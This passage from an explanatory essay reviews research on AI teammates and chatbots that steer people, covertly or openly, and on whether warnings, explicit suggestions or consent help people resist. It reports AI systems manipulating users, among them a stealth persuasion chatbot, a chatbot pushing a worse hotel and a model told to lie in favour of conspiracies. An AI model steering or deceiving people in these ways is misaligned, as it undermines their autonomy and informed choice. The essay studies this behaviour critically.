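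The messages in that study showed what the AI was proposing but not where the proposal came from. A message like "Let's rotate the table clockwise" leaves little room for hidden tactics, but a teammate built on a language model has much more because it writes its own messages.

However, covert influence through words isn't necessarily strong. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a two-way policy question,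 the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

People's views moved about ten times as far in the open conversation, so openness alone doesn't make influence weak. But the experiment doesn't show that a hidden argument is weaker than the same argument made openly, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the policy happened to come up, while the open conversation was devoted to persuasion.

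Velez and colleagues point out that, outside an experiment, a chatbot can't force anyone into a conversation like that. Openness may therefore protect people mainly by letting them avoid the conversation. Teammates have less of this protection. For example, a cook who shares a kitchen with a talking machine hears its suggestions whether or not they want to.

### Whether noticing helps people resist

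Several experiments in 2026 tested the third premise by telling people about an AI's influence and measuring how much the AI still influenced them. The results are mixed.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with chatbots that tried to change their political attitudes. Some first read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may emphasize one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. It didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally. In one of the two experiments, some people were also told which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference.

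*AI Watchdog* compared four kinds of help, delivered by a cartoon dog beside the chat window. Software checked each reply for manipulative tactics, and in two groups the dog barked and displayed a question whenever the software found one.

| Help given to participants | Share of steered choices that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
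| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no help. The researchers had expected the written reply to work best because it made people stop and think. With 30 people per group, the results can't show that it worked worse than the simpler warning, but the extra effort brought no detectable benefit.

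Strangely, the people who resisted more with the dismissible warning didn't flag more messages or report more manipulation afterward. They may have seen little point in flagging a message that had already triggered a warning, but that doesn't explain why their later ratings didn't rise. The warning may have made people hesitate without helping them see clearly what the chatbot was doing.

In other studies, people noticed the influence and were still persuaded. In one version of *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Belief still fell by about 9 points, or 0.46 standard deviations, which was not detectably less than without the notice. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that people who heard tailored arguments recognized the tailoring and reported being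 more influenced. They reported this after making their final choice, though, so they may simply have been describing accurately what had already happened.

The findings may conflict partly because the notices differed in content. Orchinik and Rand warned that the information itself might be slanted, which gave people a reason to discount it. The notice in *Just the Facts* disclosed an intention to persuade, and the same project's other results suggest that people were persuaded mostly by evidence. People can know that a speaker wants to change their minds and still find the evidence good. The topics also differed. Orchinik and Rand chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

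This matters for the table robot because its command conveys the robot's preference but not that the robot might be wrong. Saying "I think clockwise is better, but I can't tell whether there's a step behind you" would give the person the more useful kind of information.

The largest protective effect came from the labels that Smith and colleagues added to a chatbot with a harmful aim. People without labels moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief it was promoting, and people with labels moved 3.3. Of the 1,927 messages that people with labels sent, about 40% offered no resistance, 28% disputed the substance of the chatbot's claims, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People who disputed its claims more often tended to shift less, though this is only a correlation.

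People therefore mostly resisted by disagreeing with particular claims, even when an on-screen label described the chatbot's motives. This favors explicit suggestions with reasons, because people can dispute a reason, but they have no claim to dispute when a plate is left on the counter to steer them.

### Pressure to go along

The fourth premise concerns how hard it is to refuse once a person has noticed the influence. The previous section showed that the delay is equally bad whether the robot pushes or talks, so any difference in difficulty must come from social or physical pressure.

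Reactance is people's tendency to push back when something seems to threaten their freedom. Every participant who worked with the commanding table robot ended up turning the table its way, even though a robot that gives orders might be expected to provoke reactance. People can resent a system and still comply with it. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Ruijten, in which a dominant AI system was more persuasive but less liked. If reactance annoys people without making them refuse, it does little to protect their freedom.

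Conversation can also put more pressure on people than a brief cue. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants that talked with people persuaded them 42% of the time, compared with 17% for static hints. Such hints differ from steering through task actions, but the gap suggests that one way words add pressure is by letting an assistant answer an objection and try again.

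An explicit suggestion also makes refusal more obvious. A cook who walks past the plate hasn't contradicted anyone, but a person who keeps turning the table counterclockwise after being asked to switch direction has visibly refused their partner. Smith and colleagues cite research in which disclosing an adviser's bias backfired, either because people gave the biased advice too much weight or because they felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. They may feel that pressure because rejecting the advice after the adviser admits a bias looks like an accusation.

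Whether an explicit suggestion leaves people freer to refuse therefore depends on the kind of steering it is compared with. A polite proposal puts less pressure on a cook than a robot standing in front of the onions, but more than a plate the cook can ignore without anyone minding. Wording also matters. Rahman and colleagues told participants that keeping their ranking was as acceptable as changing it, and a robot could say something similar. By saying "I'd turn it clockwise, but either way works," the robot names the action and makes refusing easier, provided it then goes along with the person's choice.

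### Why compliance can't show lost freedom

Compliance rates alone don't show whether people were free to refuse. People complied with the table robot every time, but people who are free to refuse would do the same if they agreed with every proposal. A low rate wouldn't show that people were free either, because they may ignore a machine at random.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two machines are each right nine times out of ten, but one explains its proposals and the other steers silently.

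| | Person goes along when the machine is right | Person goes along when it is wrong | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that explains | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| Machine that steers | 60% | 55% | 59.5% |

People go along with the explaining machine much more often than with the steering machine, but they are also much better at refusing it when it is wrong. They go along with the steering machine about equally often whether it is right or wrong. If people also followed the explaining machine 95% of the time when it was wrong, its overall compliance would rise only to 95%, and the change for the worse would be hard to see in that figure. Detecting it requires looking at wrong suggestions separately, which is the same idea as the self-reliance score described earlier. This also works for steering, as long as researchers include machines that steer people toward worse outcomes.

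Recent experiments with bad advice cast doubt on the idea that explicit suggestions are easier to refuse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Arguing for the theory raised belief substantially and arguing against it lowered belief substantially, with neither consistently more effective. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and they trusted AI more afterward.

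Open argument therefore didn't enable people to tell good arguments from bad ones. However, later corrections undid the harm, and the model became far less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers instructed it to give only accurate information. That instruction improved the model's behavior without requiring people to get better at refusing.

People are better at telling good advice from bad when they can learn from results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant with a helpful record was more persuasive than an unhelpful one only when people received feedback. People working with a machine teammate often get weak feedback, because the score at the end of a game reflects hundreds of moves and doesn't show which suggestion helped. Participants in the table study got no feedback that would have let them judge the robot's direction.

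The Paris hotel choice in *AI Watchdog* is closer to a fair test. The chatbot promoted a hotel that had lower ratings and cost more than its neighbor, and participants could follow links to check both. Half of the people who got no warning (about 15) chose the promoted hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning (about 4).

Still, Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only at points where the chatbot was manipulating people. They don't report whether the warnings also discouraged people from following its good suggestions. They may have, because the dog barked at about four harmless replies per person in that group. A person who distrusted everything the dog barked at would have done well in this experiment without getting any better at judging advice. Orchinik and Rand raise a similar concern about their own warning and call for research on making people more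 discerning instead of more skeptical.

The comparison requires a spoken proposal and a silent maneuver with the same wrong aim, and none of these experiments had both. The kitchen would be a good place to test this. Researchers could program an agent to treat tomato soup as worth double when it isn't, have it block the onions for some partners and propose tomatoes to others, and count how many in each group kept cooking with onions.

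### How much control people want

A person who refused every bad proposal would still be reacting to whatever the machine did next. People may want to control what it does themselves. The second experiment in *Controllable Complementarity* tested this with 116 Overcooked players. The AI had a setting for each of two jobs, delivering dishes and putting onions in pots, that could encourage the job, discourage it or do neither.

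Every participant played with three versions of the AI. In one, they chose the settings before each round. In another, they could see the settings but not change them. In the last, the settings were hidden. They played three rounds with each version in each of two kitchens, then chose a partner for a final round.

People most often chose the partner they could control, and their ratings, adjusted for the team's score and the kitchen, explain why. They rated the AI 1.76 points more predictable on a 21-step scale when they could see its settings than when the settings were hidden, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. Compared with seeing fixed settings, being able to change them didn't affect predictability, but it raised ratings of effectiveness by 0.94 points and enjoyment by 0.83.

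That result complicates the argument for explicit suggestion, because telling people what a machine will do gives them only part of what they value. A robot that announces its direction and then keeps to it regardless of objections is like the partner with visible, fixed settings.

Participants also gave up points for predictability. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. They may not have known which settings scored best, so this isn't firm proof that they valued predictability over points. Still, an AI that overrode their settings to raise the score would have been working against their choice.

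The settings controlled the AI's own jobs, though, not its attempts to influence the person. An AI trained to steer people could still have steered a player who told it to stick to onions.

### Agreeing to be steered in advance

Someone could still defend silent steering on the grounds that a person can agree to it beforehand. A trainee pilot agrees that the instructor will spring emergencies on them, and announcing each one would spoil the exercise. A cook might likewise tell a machine teammate, "Put things where I'll use them if it gets the soup out faster." The placement of a plate would then influence the cook without their noticing, but they would have chosen this arrangement and could have turned it down.

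On this reply, the cook can refuse at the start of the game rather than at the counter, so how convincing it is depends on what the cook knew at the start. An aim such as "more soup" is easy to describe, but methods are harder because training can produce ones that nobody planned. The designers couldn't have listed the plate maneuver on a consent form, for example. They could instead ask for consent to broad types of steering, such as letting the machine add options but not block them.

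*Controllable Complementarity* didn't test consent to steering, but its players did set terms for the AI in advance, and their reactions suggest that breaking those terms matters. They rated the AI as less effective and less enjoyable when it seemed to depart from its settings, especially when they had chosen the settings themselves. For each point lower they rated how closely the AI followed its settings, they rated its effectiveness about 0.55 points lower when the settings were fixed and 0.73 points lower when they had chosen them.

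People can't object to a breach they don't know about. A cook who agreed to let the machine leave plates out for one purpose probably won't notice if it starts doing so for another.

Designers could address this with a review after each round. If the machine plans by predicting its partner's reactions, the software could calculate what the machine would have done if the partner's actions were fixed in advance. The review could then list the moves that differed, since the machine chose those partly for their effect on the person. This simple comparison isn't available for an agent like Hong and colleagues', whose training builds people's reactions into the value of each move.

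Consent might also weaken the steering, since a warning halved the political chatbots' influence. But a cook who shares the reward has less reason to resist than someone arguing about politics, and *Just the Facts* suggests that influence can still work after people are told about it, when they accept what it is based on.

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. When a machine works with two cooks, a plate meant to steer one can change what the other has to do. At work, a manager may turn on the steering, and employees who never saw the setting have had no chance to refuse it.
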